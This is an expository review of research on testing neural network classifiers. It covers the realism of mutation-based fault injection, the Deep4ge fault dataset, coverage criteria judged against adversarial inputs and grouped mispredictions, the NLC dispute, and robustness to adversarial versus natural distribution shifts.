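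Computer security has a partial answer to the first objection. A researcher who finds a weakness tells the software's maker privately and publishes it later, often after 90 days, so that the maker has time to repair it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting this practice to general-purpose AI, with a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and a shared centre that passes each report to every developer it may affect. The centre matters more for AI than for most software, since one attack often works on several companies' models. A deadline is harder to set for AI, because retraining may only make a failure rarer, and a developer may not be able to say when the repair is complete.

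Protected reporting addresses the fear of punishment. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a tool that lets people who work with AI providers report to the AI Office and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The office's separate tool for public complaints requires identification. Anonymous reporting may reveal faults that a company would prefer to hide, but a report doesn't give researchers a faulty version of the system to run.

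Controlled access is a more promising way to let outsiders study real faults. Approved researchers would study sensitive material on a secure computer and take away only their results. Medical researchers work this way with patients' records, and the EU already requires very large online platforms to give vetted researchers some of their data. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has no such provision. If it did, outsiders could run a new testing method on the faulty systems that regulators had examined, without anyone publishing the code. However, fewer people could check the results, and somebody would have to decide which researchers to approve.

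These objections don't apply much to the engineer's learning rate. Publishing it wouldn't help an attacker or reveal anything about a customer, although the bank might still want to keep its code private. The fault goes unrecorded because she has no reason to save a version that doesn't work. Jahangirova and colleagues suggest recording developers' intermediate versions as they build a model. They expect such studies to be expensive, but the studies could capture faults that never reach GitHub or Stack Overflow.

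## Do injected faults behave like real ones?

The engineer at the bank didn't save the digit reader that failed to learn, but a researcher could make one like it by changing the learning rate in a working program and retraining the network. The result would be a mutant, and anyone with enough computing power can make thousands. In Java, mutants were good enough for ranking sets of tests, but researchers need separate evidence for neural networks.

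### Before or after training

*DeepMutation* (2018) described two ways to make a mutant of a network. The first is to change the training program or data and train a new network. The second is to alter the weights or layers of a trained network directly. *DeepMutation* left for later the question of whether either kind of mutant resembles human mistakes.

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, based the first kind on real faults. They derived 35 kinds of change, known as mutation operators, from three earlier studies of developers' faults, including the taxonomy of 92 types. Their tool implements 24 of them. It can mislabel some training examples, delete a share of them, lower the learning rate, swap an activation function or remove a layer's bias (a constant the layer adds to its result). The researchers ignored faults that crash the program, since any test would catch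 those. They also left some operators for later, such as those that add or remove a layer, because one such change can force others throughout the network.

DeepMutation++, a tool from 2019, makes the second kind. It can add random noise to the weights, shuffle them, switch off a neuron, swap two neurons, or remove or duplicate a layer. No developer would shuffle a trained network's weights by mistake, but these mutants could still behave like real faults, because in Java, how a mutant looked was a poor guide to how it behaved.

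They also take far less computing time. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* cites one measurement in which MuFF, another tool that alters weights, made mutants about 61 times as fast as DeepCrime, and another that found a difference of about 150 times. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) gives the details behind the larger figure. On one small digit-recognition network, the analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime. DeepCrime spends most of its time on training because it has to train every mutant several times to separate the effect of the change from luck.

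### How to measure the resemblance

An input "kills" a trained copy of a mutant if the original network gets that input right and the mutant gets it wrong. Because this can vary from one training to the next, researchers train the original and the mutant several times each and compare them in pairs. The killing probability of an input *t* is

*killing probability = mutant copies that t kills ÷ all mutant copies*

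The same calculation works for a real fault, with the developer's faulty program in place of the mutant. A mutant behaves like the fault to the extent that the same inputs kill both. Write *M(t)* for the killing probability of input *t* on the mutant and *F(t)* for its killing probability on the real fault, and add up over all test inputs. The two usual measures are

*coupling strength = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) ÷ Σ M(t)*

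*intersection over union = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) ÷ Σ max(M(t), F(t))*

Coupling strength shows how far the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the fault. Intersection over union, or overlap for short, also takes account of inputs that expose the fault but miss the mutant. Here is an example with three inputs and five trainings:

| Test input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
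|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The coupling strength is 1.0 ÷ 1.4, or 0.71, and the overlap is 1.0 ÷ 2.4, or 0.42. The third input exposes the real fault in every training run and never exposes the mutant, so it lowers the overlap but not the coupling strength.

For this reason, a mutant can have a high coupling strength without having much in common with the fault. After the repair, for example, the Stack Overflow developer's digit classifier read about 9,500 of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly. If the faulty version output "zero" for everything, it was still right about the 1,000 or so zeros, so about 8,500 images kill it. If an unrelated mutant misreads 950 of the 9,500 images, spread evenly over the ten digits, about 850 of those also kill the faulty version. The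 coupling strength is then 0.89, but the overlap is only about 0.10. Almost any mutant would have a high coupling strength with a fault this severe, because most of the images that kill the mutant would also kill the faulty version.

### A comparison on 86 real faults

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, by the same three researchers as *TensorMutation*, had already used these measures to compare DeepCrime with DeepMutation++. The study covered 86 real faults: 25 from DeepFD, 24 from Defects4ML, 18 from DeepLocalize and 19 from CleanML, a set of datasets with errors such as missing values and duplicate entries. All 86 concern classification, and none crashes the program. The researchers trained each faulty program, each repaired program and each DeepCrime mutant five times. DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per fault, so a typical fault required about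 765 training runs. The researchers ran DeepMutation++ both with its default settings and with changes of increasing strength.

DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults (65%) and the highest median overlap for 64 (74%). Statistical tests on the medians showed that the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. These counts slightly favor DeepCrime because the researchers gave it the ties, reasoning that its best mutants were more realistic. For at least four faults, both tools had a median of zero on both measures, so those ties shouldn't count as wins. Without those four, DeepCrime still leads on 52 of the remaining 82 faults for coupling strength and 60 for overlap.

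DeepCrime's mutants are more realistic than DeepMutation++'s, but they still resemble real faults only partly. Most of DeepCrime's operators had median coupling strengths between 0.50 and 0.60 and median overlaps between about 0.15 and 0.25. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues, 2026) found similar overlaps, mostly between 0.15 and 0.30, on three of the same collections. A few mutants came close to 1, but no operator produced such mutants reliably. The best DeepMutation++ operators reached a coupling strength of about 0.50 and an overlap of about 0.18, roughly the same as DeepCrime's worst.

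### Is an overlap of 0.2 low?

We shouldn't expect a perfect overlap of 1, because even two batches of trainings with the same real fault wouldn't overlap perfectly. Suppose that an input kills a faulty program in half of all trainings. It might kill two copies in one batch of five trainings and three in the next. If the batches are independent and all the inputs are like this one, the expected overlap between the batches is only about 0.6. An overlap of 0.2 is still far below that, and inputs that kill the program every time would raise the expected figure.

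Ahmed and colleagues compared injected faults with arbitrary damage. They wanted mutants as realistic as DeepCrime's without the retraining. They collected 25,252 pairs of original and mutated networks, made with 11 of DeepCrime's operators, and used most of them to train another network to predict how each operator changes the weights. Their tool, TensorMutation, applies the predicted change to a trained network. As a control, they also changed the weights by the same amount as each predicted change, but in an arbitrary direction. They then compared all the mutants with 12 real faults.

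| Source of the mutants | Median overlap with 12 real faults |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of matched size | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

DeepCrime did only slightly better than the random changes. It had the higher overlap for seven faults and the lower for three, and every method scored zero for the other two. TensorMutation was significantly better than DeepMutation++, but its leads over DeepCrime and the random changes could be due to chance. Twelve faults are too few to show that deriving DeepCrime from real faults adds nothing. The random changes also had an advantage, because their size came from a model that had learned from DeepCrime. Even so, much of the measured resemblance seems to come from doing about the right amount of damage. Some inputs are close to the boundary between two digits, and almost any disturbance will change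 how they are classified.

The amount of damage also caps the overlap. If a mutant's killing probabilities add up to a quarter of the fault's, the overlap can't exceed 0.25, even if every input that kills the mutant also kills the fault. On the ten faults with enough kills to analyse, the total for DeepCrime's mutants was typically about 24% of the real fault's. DeepCrime is designed to produce mutants that are detectable but not too easy to detect, so it discards those that at least 90% of inputs would kill, a limit that doesn't apply to real faults.

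DeepMutation++ is more tightly restricted, because by default it keeps a mutant only if its accuracy is at least 90% of the original's. For the digit classifier, a mutant's accuracy would have to stay above about 85%, while the real typo reduced accuracy to 10%. Such a mutant's overlap with the typo could be at most a little over 0.1, unless it also corrected some of the original's errors. Part of DeepCrime's lead may therefore come from this setting and not from the difference between changing the program and changing the weights. Lowering the accuracy threshold would be a simple way to test this.

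### Hard to catch or true to life

Whether low overlap matters depends on what the mutants are for. Someone improving a set of tests may prefer mutants that few inputs expose, because catching them takes better tests. But mutants used to check whether a repair tool works on developers' mistakes need to behave like those mistakes.

Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues scored mutants on difficulty and realism and found little connection between the two. In the DeepFD collection, about a quarter of the mutants were above the median on both, a quarter were below on both, and the rest were divided between those above only on difficulty and those above only on realism, roughly as expected if the two were unrelated. A test designer who picks the hardest mutants therefore can't assume that they are also the most realistic.

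They then used three collections to try to select operators and settings that often produced mutants with both qualities, and tested the selection on Defects4ML. It cut the number of mutants from 4,939 to 2,194, which is valuable when each one needs several trainings. The share above the median on both qualities rose from 22% to 27%, but the medians hardly moved, so the typical mutant was little closer to a real fault than before.

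### Faults that DeepCrime cannot make

All these figures concern faults that researchers could compare with a mutant of the same program, so they don't measure how many developers' faults a mutation tool could recreate. In their audit of public collections, Jahangirova and colleagues compared the changes in each of 305 faults with DeepCrime's 24 mutation operators. The operators covered every change in only 62 of the faults (20%).

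Two collections lower this figure. SFData consists of tensor-shape faults, which DeepCrime isn't designed to inject, and TFBugs2018 uses TensorFlow directly, while DeepCrime works only with Keras. Without those two, the share is 61 of 142, or 43%. Three of the five auditors had built DeepCrime, so they had no obvious reason to make it look limited.

Even the 43% figure depends on a lenient counting rule. The auditors counted a fault with several changes if DeepCrime had an operator for each, but the tool makes only one change at a time, and 38% of the faults involve more than one. They also matched changes to operators without injecting the faults to see how the networks behaved.

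Some of the gaps involve common mistakes, such as missing layers and badly prepared data. DeepCrime has no operator that removes a layer, and its data operators damage the training examples instead of the code that prepares them. It also couldn't recreate the bank engineer's excessive learning rate, because its operator only lowers the rate.

One advantage of mutants is that a tool can inject them into any program it supports, including networks much larger than the beginners' MNIST classifiers that dominate the public collections. Jahangirova and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which repair tools did better on real faults than on mutants, because the mutants were in more complex models. They recommend using both kinds of fault.

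### Mutants judged against other mutants

The comparison on 86 faults measures how closely mutants resemble "real" faults, but 67 of the 86 come from collections whose entries the audit found to be mostly unfaithful copies. More trainings can't solve this problem. If those 67 were as faithful as the audited entries from the same collections, about 27 would match their source in both the faulty code and the repair, and about 17 would meet all four of the audit's conditions. These are rough estimates, because the researchers kept only faults that ran and suited their tools, and those may be better or worse copies than average.

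The other 19, from CleanML, involve real data errors, but CleanML supplies no definitive corrected version of the data. The researchers applied every relevant cleaning method to each dataset and treated the one that gave the best accuracy as the repair. CleanML had used older kinds of model, so they also wrote the network themselves, and no developer ever had these faults in that program.

Jahangirova and colleagues point out that rebuilding a fault from a vague Stack Overflow post and filling the gaps by hand is not very different from making a mutant. In Defects4ML, for example, some rebuilt faults differed from the originals in their number of training rounds, batch size, activation function or loss function, and DeepCrime has an operator for changing each of these. A DeepCrime mutant might therefore resemble the rebuilt fault more than the one the developer reported. DeepCrime and DeepFD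 aren't independent sources either, since both drew partly on the same taxonomy.

If this were inflating DeepCrime's results, its lead should be largest in the least faithful collections.

| Collection | Faithful copies in the audit | Faults DeepCrime's operators cover | DeepCrime leads on coupling | DeepCrime leads on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 6% | 53% | 60% | 80% |
| DeepLocalize | 29% | 50% | 44% | 72% |
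| Defects4ML | 43% | 34% | 75% | 71% |

The less faithful a collection is, the more of its faults DeepCrime's operators cover, as the suspicion would predict. DeepCrime's lead over DeepMutation++ on overlap also shrinks slightly as the copies become more faithful, but its lead on coupling is largest in Defects4ML, the most faithful of the three. Three collections are too few to establish a trend, and these mixed results give no strong reason to doubt that DeepCrime's mutants are closer to real faults than DeepMutation++'s are. The absolute values are much less certain, because nobody knows how much they would change if every fault were authentic.

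Bad copies can also make mutants look less realistic than they are. Three of the four faults on which both tools had a median of zero share one artificial dataset. For one of them, Ahmed and colleagues report that the 200 test inputs include only two distinct inputs, which matches the program the audit criticised for using rows of ones and rows of zeros. Almost every mutant of such a program still gets every test input right, so it has no failures to compare.

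DeepCrime's mutants are also less severe than the collected faults, and Ahmed and colleagues suspect that this is partly because people notice and report severe faults more often. A mutant that lowers accuracy by two percentage points may therefore resemble unnoticed faults more closely than it resembles the collected ones.

A cleaner comparison would use only faults that passed the audit and still reproduce. Outside SFData there are 20 of those, and some may not involve classification tasks that the tools can handle. With so few faults, only a large difference between tools would be detectable.

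### Fourteen thousand training runs

Some researchers skip real faults and build large collections of artificial ones. For *Deep4ge*, Jahan (2026) took 59 programs from Stack Overflow, repaired them by hand so that they ran, and injected faults with 27 operators. Some of these operators came from DeepCrime, and others change layers, which DeepCrime can't do. The collection contains 14,227 training runs, 9,845 with a deliberate fault and 4,382 without. For each run, it records 30 quantities after every pass through the training data, such as the loss, the accuracy and the size of the gradients. It is meant for training and comparing tools that recognise a fault from how training progresses.

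No public collection of real faults comes close to this size, but the number of runs overstates the variety because the faulty runs include repeated trainings of the same mutant. If each mutant contributed 15 runs, the number Jahan's procedure requires, there are only about 660 mutants.

The selection also favours faults that are easy to see in the overall accuracy. Jahan kept a mutant only if its accuracy differed significantly from the original's, by at least half a standard deviation, and dropped the rest as probably equivalent to the original. Some of the dropped mutants could still be faulty. Suppose a mutant misclassifies every barred 7, 20 of 10,000 test images show a barred 7, and accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point between trainings. The mutant loses 0.2 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, so the rule would drop it.

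The "correct" labels are uncertain too. Jahan checked that these programs ran and trained, but not that they were right. People had originally posted them on a help site, so some may still contain a real fault.

Even the injected faults were hard to detect. Jahan tested an untuned standard classifier on programs it hadn't been trained on. Given only the measurements from the end of training, it scored 0.816 on F1, a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms. Labelling every run as faulty would score 0.818. On a stricter measure, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1, it scored 0.150. With measurements from the whole of training it scored 0.227, so the earlier measurements add some information.

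The mix of faults in Deep4ge depends on which mutation operators fit the programs and which mutants pass the selection. Only 3% of the faulty runs have an activation fault, whereas wrong activation functions make up 14% of the individual faults in the five public collections, more than any other type. Jahan's classifier had an F1 score of zero for activation faults when it had to identify the fault type. Jahan warns that the injected faults may not represent natural ones. A tool that performs well on Deep4ge as a whole could miss activation faults, the mistake that developers post about most often.

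## Do adversarial inputs show which test sets find faults?

Suppose the bank has a million photographs of cheques and can pay people to label 1,000 of them to test its digit reader. It wants the 1,000 most likely to expose faults. Since 2017, researchers have proposed many coverage criteria for neural networks. These criteria score a set of test images before anyone labels them. To check whether a criterion works, researchers need to know which test sets find more faults, and most have used adversarial inputs to determine this.

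### What neuron coverage counts

Programmers often score their tests by code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Coverage is a rough guide to whether tests find faults. In the railway's fare program, the tests at ages 30 and 70 run both branches of the code but miss the fault, while the test at exactly 65 runs only one branch and finds it. Coverage is still useful for finding code that no test has run.

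Code coverage is much less useful for a neural network, because processing almost any image runs almost all of the code. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, instead counts active neurons, which are those whose output for an image exceeds a chosen threshold.

*neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test image activates ÷ all neurons*

The table shows invented outputs for a network with four neurons and a threshold of 0.5.

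| Test image | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50% |
| A 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 75% |
| A 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 100% |

Three images are enough for full neuron coverage. But a 7 with a bar through it might activate neurons A, B and C together, which none of the three images did, and the network might misclassify it. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that unusual behaviour still occurs after neuron coverage reaches 100%.

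Later criteria are harder to satisfy.

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| K-multisection coverage | Outputs in more sections of each neuron's usual range, typically cut into 1,000 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Outputs above or below the range seen in training |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Outputs above that range only |
| Top-k neuron coverage | More neurons that have ranked among the most active in their layer |
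| Sign-Sign Coverage | More pairs of neurons in which switching the first on or off also switches one in the next layer |
| Surprise coverage | A wider spread of differences from the training data |

Sign-Sign Coverage adapts a strict rule for testing conventional software. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes its aim as observing every combination of neuron activations in each pair of successive layers. Surprise coverage is based on how far the network's response to each test image departs from its responses in training, rather than on a count of parts of the network. It measures how much of the range of these departures the test set covers.

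### The coverage or the search?

Several papers that proposed coverage criteria tested them in a similar way. They added an equal number of adversarial inputs to a set of natural images, found that coverage rose, and concluded that their criterion responded to inputs that reveal errors. But the larger set had twice as many images, and under most of these criteria an extra image can raise coverage but never lower it.

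Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, started with 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, which gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial inputs raised it to 63.83%, and adding 5,000 more natural images raised it to 64.50%.

A second objection concerns tools that use coverage to search for errors. Such a tool alters an image repeatedly, keeps the versions that raise coverage, and reports those that the model gets wrong. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argue that these tools probably find errors because they search for adversarial inputs, not because they raise coverage. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial inputs were spread throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images were very sparse in it. A tool that searches for adversarial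 inputs would then find them almost anywhere, even without trying to raise coverage.

To test this explanation, someone has to run the same search with and without coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, came close. They gave an ordinary attack a second goal, which in simplified form makes it maximise

*loss + λ × reward for activating more neurons*

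where λ sets how much the second goal matters. They expected higher coverage to give better test sets. Instead, it led to fewer errors, less natural images, and wrong answers that favoured particular classes.

The drop in errors is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because adding almost any second goal to an attack makes it worse at the first. A set of images that reached high coverage in some other way might expose more errors. The errors were also successful attacks, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistakes on natural images. But it does undermine the claim that pursuing coverage helps a search find errors. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites another comparison that undermines this claim, in which projected gradient descent, which ignores coverage, was more effective than DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool.

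Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, used coverage as a filter instead of a goal. They altered photographs of crowds, for example by adjusting the brightness or adding an adversarial pattern, and collected those on which a person-detection model did much worse. In some runs they kept a photograph only if it also raised coverage. Retraining the model on the collected photographs considerably improved its performance on altered photographs, but they found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped. A filter doesn't direct the search away from errors, so this experiment avoids the main weakness of the Harel-Canada experiment, although the filter may have left fewer photographs for retraining.

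### What happens when every test set is the same size?

In their main study, Chen and colleagues removed the effect of size by building test sets with the same number of images. They built 500 sets for each model and attack, and gave each set a random share of adversarial inputs. They calculated the rank correlation between this share and the set's coverage. A value of 1 means ordering the sets by share gives the same order as ordering them by coverage, −1 means the orders are opposite, and 0 means they are unrelated.

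K-multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 in only one of the 29 combinations of model and attack, and a significantly negative correlation in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage did best among the five criteria that count parts of the network, but it reached 0.4 in only five combinations.

Sign-Sign Coverage takes so long to compute that Chen and colleagues tried it on just one model and one attack, with 200 test sets. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage, but one model and one attack are too few to judge the criterion in general. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues later tried to compute Sign-Sign Coverage, their results on one network differed from those its proposers had published, and on the other networks the program stopped with errors.

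Whether a criterion looks good can also depend on the attack. On one CIFAR-10 model, neuron boundary coverage correlated at 0.65 with the share of adversarial inputs from the fast gradient sign method. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that will fool the model, the correlation was 0.01. Chen and colleagues explain that the first attack doesn't minimize its changes, so its images more easily push neurons outside their usual range.

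Surprise coverage did better, with one version reaching a correlation of at least 0.4 on five of the nine models and 0.91 on MNIST. But someone has to choose an upper limit on surprise, above which an image counts as irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of the images, one correlation went from 0.68 to −0.86, presumably because many adversarial inputs were in that tenth.

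The test sets most relevant to the bank contained only natural images. For these, Chen and colleagues compared coverage with the share of images that the model got wrong. Of 61 correlations, 45 were not significant and none reached 0.4. The correlation of 0.91 on MNIST fell to 0.12.

Part of that fall occurs because the natural sets contain similar numbers of errors. The MNIST model was right 98.68% of the time, so a random set of 1,000 natural images contains about 13 errors, and most sets contain between 6 and 20. No criterion could easily rank sets that differ so little. The mixed sets varied far more, from almost no adversarial images to almost all. The low correlations therefore don't prove that surprise coverage is useless for natural images, and the 0.91 doesn't show that it is useful for them, since that correlation may only measure how well the criterion separates altered images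 from unaltered ones.

Yan, Chen and colleagues revised the study in 2023 as *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, using some different models, and reached more positive conclusions. Surprise coverage again tended to rise with the share of errors. The criteria that count parts of the network tended to rise with the number of classes in the test set, for example the number of different digits. These criteria rose with the share of errors only among test sets limited to a tenth of the classes. That could help someone generating new tests from a narrow set of images, such as only 7s, but it is less useful to the bank because its cheques contain every digit.

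*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several criteria with a single tool and also concludes that many are not sensitive to how well a test set detects defects. But in all this work, "defects" and "errors" usually mean mispredictions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether different mispredictions came from the same bug.

### Counting groups of errors instead

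Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to deal with that problem by grouping similar mispredictions, the method that gave 85 "faults" for a LeNet-5 digit network. They formed the groups in three steps:

1. Describe each image that the model gets wrong with 512 numbers from VGG-16, a separate network that responds to features such as shapes and colours. Add the correct label and the model's wrong answer.
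2. Compress these descriptions and group the images whose descriptions are close together.
3. Discard images that belong to no group, and count each remaining group as one fault.

They then drew random test sets of natural images, 60 for each of five sizes, and counted how many groups each set reached. They repeated this for six combinations of model and dataset, which gave 30 comparisons for each way of scoring a test set. Seven of the scores were coverage criteria, and another was geometric diversity, which uses only the images and not the model being tested.

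Geometric diversity treats each image's VGG-16 features as an arrow and calculates the squared volume that the arrows span. For two arrows of length 1 at an angle θ, this is sin²θ. Two very different images might have arrows at right angles, which gives 1, while two similar images might have arrows 10 degrees apart, which gives about 0.03.

Diversity correlated significantly and positively with the number of groups in all 30 comparisons. The coverage criteria did so in only 18 of 210, where chance alone would produce about five. Coverage and diversity were mostly unrelated.

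The correlations for diversity were weak, typically about 0.3, so diversity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many groups a test set reaches. They were also strangely uniform. With 60 test sets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.25 to be significant. If the true correlation is about 0.3, roughly a third of the results should fall below that threshold by chance, yet none of the 30 did. The comparisons may not be fully independent, but it would be good for another team to repeat the experiment.

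Circularity is also a risk, because the same VGG-16 features define both the groups and the diversity score. A set with more varied features may reach more groups for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues looked for a related problem by grouping all the test images, including those the model got right. Test sets that reached more of these general groups did not reach more of the error groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but if almost every test set reached almost every general group, the check could not have revealed much. Using one network's features for the groups and another's for the diversity score would be more convincing.

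### Are the groups real faults?

Diversity's advantage depends on counting the groups as faults. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the plain misprediction rate.

They checked whether the images in a group share a cause by retraining the model on some of them. For each of the ten largest groups for each of two models, they retrained the model on its original data plus 85% of the group's images and tested it on the other 15%. If the images do share a cause, the retrained model should get many of the remaining ones right and improve less on other groups.

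| Model | Accuracy on the same group | Accuracy on other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The model had originally got all of these images wrong, so the groups clearly differ in some way. But a network usually improves on images that resemble those it has just trained on, so a group of similar images could pass this test even if its errors had the same root cause as those in the next group. Retraining on the original data alone would probably correct some of the errors too, since training results vary. Without that control, the improvement on other groups is hard to interpret.

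The classifier with the typo shows how groups of errors can differ from root causes. The grouping uses the correct label, so a network that always outputs "zero" would probably have at least nine groups of errors, all from one line of code. Conversely, two faults might both make a model read some 7s as 1s, and the method could put those errors in one group.

This may not matter much for the bank's purpose, because a test set that reveals ten kinds of error is more useful than one that reveals the same kind ten times, even if all ten kinds have one cause. On this evidence, the bank has a modest reason to label a varied set of cheques and little reason to choose cheques for their neuron coverage.

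### The dispute over Neural Coverage

Neural Coverage, or NLC, appeared in 2023 and was meant to fix the weaknesses of earlier criteria. It has no thresholds or sections. For each layer of the network, it looks at how much the neurons' outputs vary across the test set, and how they vary together:

*NLC of a layer = sum of the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons ÷ (number of neurons)²*

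Each neuron also pairs with itself, which gives its variance. The NLC of the whole network is the sum over its layers.

Kim and colleagues object that this isn't coverage in the usual sense, because adding a test can lower it. Suppose a layer has one neuron, and two test images make it output 10 and −10. The variance is 100. Adding two more images with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the first two images.

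The original version of NLC deals with this by updating the score only when it rises, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the images with 5 and −5 come first, the score goes from 25 to 62.5. If those with 10 and −10 come first, it stays at 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

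The dispute is also about ground truth. To judge which test sets were better, the NLC paper assumed some rankings. One was that a set of successful adversarial inputs should have higher coverage than the original test set, and many existing criteria gave that result. Another involved a set called AP, made by adding adversarial changes to 1,000 of the 10,000 test images without changing the model's answers. The paper assumed that AP should score lower than the original test set because it was smaller and caused no mispredictions. Only NLC ranked the two sets that way, and the paper counted this in NLC's favour.

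Kim and colleagues argue that both rankings confuse coverage with the ability to reveal faults. The single test with the 65-year-old passenger finds the fault in the fare program despite its low coverage. They also doubt that a set like AP is weak. To check, they altered CIFAR-10 test images the same way and ran them on 101 mutants from DeepCrime, the tool that imitates developers' mistakes. The original test set killed 44 mutants, and the altered set killed 46.

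A difference of two mutants is far too small to show that the altered set is stronger. But under the proposers' ranking it should be weaker, and in this experiment it wasn't. The result also relies on another proxy, since DeepCrime's mutants only partly resemble real faults. Kim and colleagues say they use mutants because nobody has a comprehensive collection of real faults.

The critics have some stake in the outcome. Three of the five built DeepCrime, and the other two helped invent surprise coverage, a rival to NLC. This hardly affects the objections about order and adding tests, which anyone can check with the four numbers above, but it matters more for the choice of mutants as the standard.

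To compare criteria more safely, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a small test set and adding to it, so that each set contains the one before. The later sets can't be weaker, so researchers can see how strongly each criterion responds without guessing which set is better. They also recommend comparing criteria on many kinds of fault, preferably real ones, whereas most earlier evaluations used only adversarial inputs.

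### When adversarial inputs are the right test

The altered images in that experiment did about as well as the originals, even though the unmutated model gave the same answers on both. Kim and colleagues explain this by the altered images' position near the model's decision boundaries, the dividing lines between one answer and another. Suppose a model gives a clear 7 a score of 99% for "7". An attacker could change the pixels until the score drops to 60% but the answer is still "7". If the bank later retrains the model and a boundary moves slightly, the model will probably still read the clear 7 correctly, but it may now misread the altered one. A set of such images could therefore reveal changes that ordinary test images miss.

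This makes adversarial changes a reasonable way to create tests, especially for comparing two versions of the same model, but not a good way to judge which other test sets find faults. A criterion can respond strongly to slightly altered pixels and still not help find a weakness such as the barred 7.

In security testing, by contrast, an adversarial input can itself be the failure. If a fraudster alters a cheque so that the bank's software reads a 1 as a 7, the bank loses money, even though no honest customer would have written the digit that way. A test set with many successful attacks is then good by definition, provided a fraudster could carry out those attacks. Most of the attacks in these studies set the value of each pixel directly. Someone with a pen can't do that, so even to test for fraud, the bank would need to alter cheques on paper and scan them.

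## Does robustness to adversarial inputs predict failures in use?

A fraudster who alters a cheque wants the bank's digit reader to fail. An honest customer with unusual handwriting doesn't, but the reader may misread both cheques. If *p* is the share of cheques that someone has altered to fool the reader, then

*failure rate = (1 − p) × error on honest cheques + p × error on altered cheques*

Attacking a model before it goes into use might help predict either of the two errors, but it can't measure *p*, which depends on what criminals do.

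### A failure that exists and a failure that happens

Researchers usually report robustness as a worst-case error. They first state which changes to an image they allow, such as small changes in brightness. The worst-case error is the share of test images that the model gets wrong under at least one allowed change. An attack that finds such a change proves that a failure exists, but it may miss failures that a better search would find, so its success rate is only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

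The bank can know that a failure exists without knowing how often it will occur. In an invented example, an image of a 7 has 784 pixels, and a speck of dust can blacken any one of them. Model A misreads the 7 when the speck lands on one particular pixel, while Model B misreads it when the speck lands on any of 100 other pixels.

| Where the speck lands | Model A misreads the 7 | Model B misreads the 7 |
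|---|---|---|
| On the worst pixel for that model | always | always |
| On any pixel, all equally likely | 0.13% of the time | 12.8% of the time |
| Always on A's weak pixel, because of a scratch on the scanner | always | never |

On this image, the two models have the same worst-case error. With randomly scattered dust, A fails a hundredth as often as B, but with the scratched scanner, only A fails. Only the distribution of specks differs between the rows. Without knowing that distribution, we can't work out how often a model will fail from the fact that it can fail. A fraudster who knows the model and can place the speck will choose the worst pixel every time, so worst-case error is a natural measure for security.

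Proving that a failure doesn't exist is more informative. If we can prove that no allowed change to an image fools the model, then those changes can't cause a failure on that image, however often each one occurs. The proof covers only the allowed changes, though, so a 7 written with a crossbar could still fool the model.

### Photographs that nobody altered

Models that resist attacks might still tend to make fewer ordinary mistakes, even if this isn't logically necessary. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 ImageNet classifiers, 86 of which had some feature meant to make them more robust. They tested the classifiers on images altered with noise, simulated fog or projected gradient descent, and on unaltered photographs from new sources, which they call natural distribution shifts. One such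 source is ImageNetV2, for which another team collected new photographs by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set.

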